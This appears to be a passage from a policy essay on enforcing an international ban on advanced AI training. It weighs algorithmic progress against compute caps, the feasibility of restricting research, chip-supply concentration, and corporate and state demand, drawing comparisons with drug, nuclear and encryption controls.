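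There is also evidence that a compute cap would itself slow the improvement of algorithms. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) retrained small models with older and newer methods. At about 10¹⁵ FLOP, all the innovations it tested made training only 7.9 times more efficient in total, whereas the 2024 study implies a gain of 22,000 times over a decade. The paper attributes most of the difference to the switch to the transformer and a better balance between model size and training data, both of which help large models much more than small ones. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* calculates that the gains that do not depend on scale amounted to only about 2.6 times from 2012 to 2023, or 9 per cent a year.

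If this is right, researchers limited to small runs might struggle even to recognise a good idea. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* gives the example of a method that doubles efficiency at 10¹⁵ FLOP and improves it a thousandfold at 10²⁵. A researcher would have to test it at many scales to discover this.

However, the experiments stopped at 10¹⁸ FLOP, and the paper extrapolated the results to 10²³ FLOP, which is 100,000 times more compute. The experiments also left out improvements in data and in later stages of training, which may account for much of the recent progress. Regulators should therefore plan for the limit to fall at least threefold a year, and be ready for it to fall tenfold, until they have evidence that the ban is slowing progress.

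### Can governments restrict ideas?

If algorithms kept improving, ordinary home computers would eventually be enough for dangerous training. Scher and colleagues doubt that governments could monitor these computers and think it would be wrong to try. They want to restrict research on algorithms for this reason and because they also fear sudden discoveries. They acknowledge that such restrictions are "normally a bad idea".

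*Why a research ban?*, from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, concedes that no law can stop scientists from thinking about algorithms in private, and that some might secretly share results. But it argues that a ban on publishing would still deter perhaps 99.9 per cent of people and nearly all corporations. The percentage is a guess, but the general point is sound, because most researchers want a legal job and large companies can't easily hide a research department.

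Enforcement would concentrate on a fairly small group, since Scher and colleagues estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills. Governments could interview them, track where they worked, and place American and Chinese auditors in high-risk organisations. They could also offer them other work, as an international centre founded in 1994 did for Soviet nuclear scientists who might otherwise have sold their knowledge.

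Drug law is a poor precedent for controlling information, because the treaties control substances, and a chemist can generally publish a new way to make one. The closer precedent is the US Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which made information about nuclear weapons secret from the moment anyone produced it, even in a private laboratory. American courts have never settled whether this is constitutional. In 1979 the government tried to stop a magazine, *The Progressive*, from publishing the "secret" of the hydrogen bomb, then dropped the case before the Supreme Court could rule.

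Encryption is a less encouraging example. The United States used its arms export rules to restrict encryption technology until 1996, but by then strong encryption software was already circulating abroad. An AI algorithm is as easy to copy as that software was. Nuclear secrets were easier to protect because anyone who learned them still needed uranium or plutonium to build a bomb. Whether AI is more like encryption or nuclear weapons depends on how many chips a developer still needs after learning the algorithm.

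Some critics think a compute cap could make matters worse by holding back the best-equipped companies while smaller groups caught up. The research ban is meant to prevent this, but it could drive the remaining work towards people who ignored the law and took fewer precautions. Similarly, when the League of Nations tightened control of licensed heroin factories, some producers moved to secret ones. Those producers could still sell a familiar drug, whereas an underground AI researcher would have to make new discoveries, probably with fewer colleagues and little access to large computers.

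A partial ban could still be useful. The current rate of improvement is threefold a year. If the ban cut that pace to a tenth, ten years would bring only as much progress as one year does now, and the limit would have to fall to a third of its starting level over the decade. That would be manageable, but if the ban only halved the pace, the limit would have to fall by a factor of about 240. Restricting research is the hardest part of the treaty to defend, but a fixed compute limit could not last long without it.

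### Poppies and chips

Farmers can grow opium poppies in many countries, and if a government destroys one crop, they may plant another elsewhere the next year. Advanced AI chips are far harder to make. Scher and colleagues reported in late 2025 that Nvidia designed most of them and that the Taiwanese company TSMC made about 90 per cent of the most advanced processors. Probably only two or three plants could make the generation of chips that most AI systems used. Two or three companies dominated the supply of the special memory AI chips need, and only the Dutch company ASML made one of the machines essential to manufacturing the chips.

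Despite India's near-monopoly on legal opium, farmers elsewhere still grow poppies illegally, and they can save seed for the next crop. By contrast, a smuggler cannot build a chip factory in secret. AI chips also last only a few years, so if governments controlled new production, any hidden stock would gradually wear out.

Ownership is concentrated too. In April 2026, Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reported that five large cloud companies owned over two-thirds of the world's AI compute, so inspectors could cover most of it by dealing with those companies. But nearly a third would still belong to others, and the danger depends on the absolute number of unmonitored chips. A buyer who hid 1,000 H100-class chips, a negligible share of the world total, could complete a forbidden run in about 12 days at full speed, or about a month at a more realistic speed.

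The concentration may not last either. China already makes some significant AI chips, although Scher and colleagues treat this as a small exception. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that the United States restricts China's access to advanced chips but has allowed some sales under licence, including Nvidia's H200. The restrictions give Chinese companies a reason to make their own chips, while the sales add to the number of chips that inspectors would later have to find.

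Control would also depend heavily on Taiwan, which could not easily join a treaty led by China. Scher and colleagues suggest copying the arrangement for Taiwan's nuclear power, which is inspected under an agreement with the United States and the International Atomic Energy Agency. That could work in peacetime, but a conflict over the island could end the inspections and damage the chip factories. Other countries would then have a strong reason to build their own.

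For now, the supply of chips is easier to control than the supply of opium, which is an advantage for an AI ban. The advantage is greatest if governments act while there are few chip manufacturers. Better algorithms would reduce it, because a developer who needs fewer chips can rely more on old or smuggled ones.

### Who wants the forbidden product?

People addicted to heroin keep buying it when the price rises or the law becomes harsher. Their money pays for new smugglers and laboratories whenever police shut down the old ones. Patients in pain have a legitimate need, which the medical exception can meet.

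Demand for advanced AI comes mostly from companies and governments. Epoch AI's *Publications* reports that Anthropic alone spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. A company that spends this much expects to sell something better than its competitors offer. It also has premises, bank accounts and shareholders, so courts can punish it much more easily than they can punish an anonymous smuggler.

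Under a ban, companies could still meet part of the commercial demand by selling existing models and building businesses around them. They would still have reason to ask for larger allowances and looser definitions, as opioid manufacturers did with their quotas. But a company gains much less from breaking the rules if its rivals have to obey them too, and most would probably accept a limit that applied to everyone.

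Demand driven by state rivalry is harder to satisfy. China's latest five-year plan calls on the country to "seize the commanding heights" of science and technology, according to War on the Rocks' *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026). President Trump has called superintelligence "almost completely good" and opposes global rules on it. The League of Nations could do little when Japan's government itself ran the forbidden trade, supplying heroin to occupied Manchuria. With AI, the United States and China are the governments most likely to want the forbidden product, and they would also have to enforce the ban.

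A government's demand for AI, unlike a user's demand for heroin, depends partly on what its rival does. A government that fears losing a race has less reason to continue if its rival has demonstrably stopped. Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, argues that the two countries could agree on warning signs and enforceable brakes without trusting each other, provided each was confident that the other was also constrained. The AI dialogue they announced in September 2026 does not yet offer that confidence, because it has no means of verification or enforcement.
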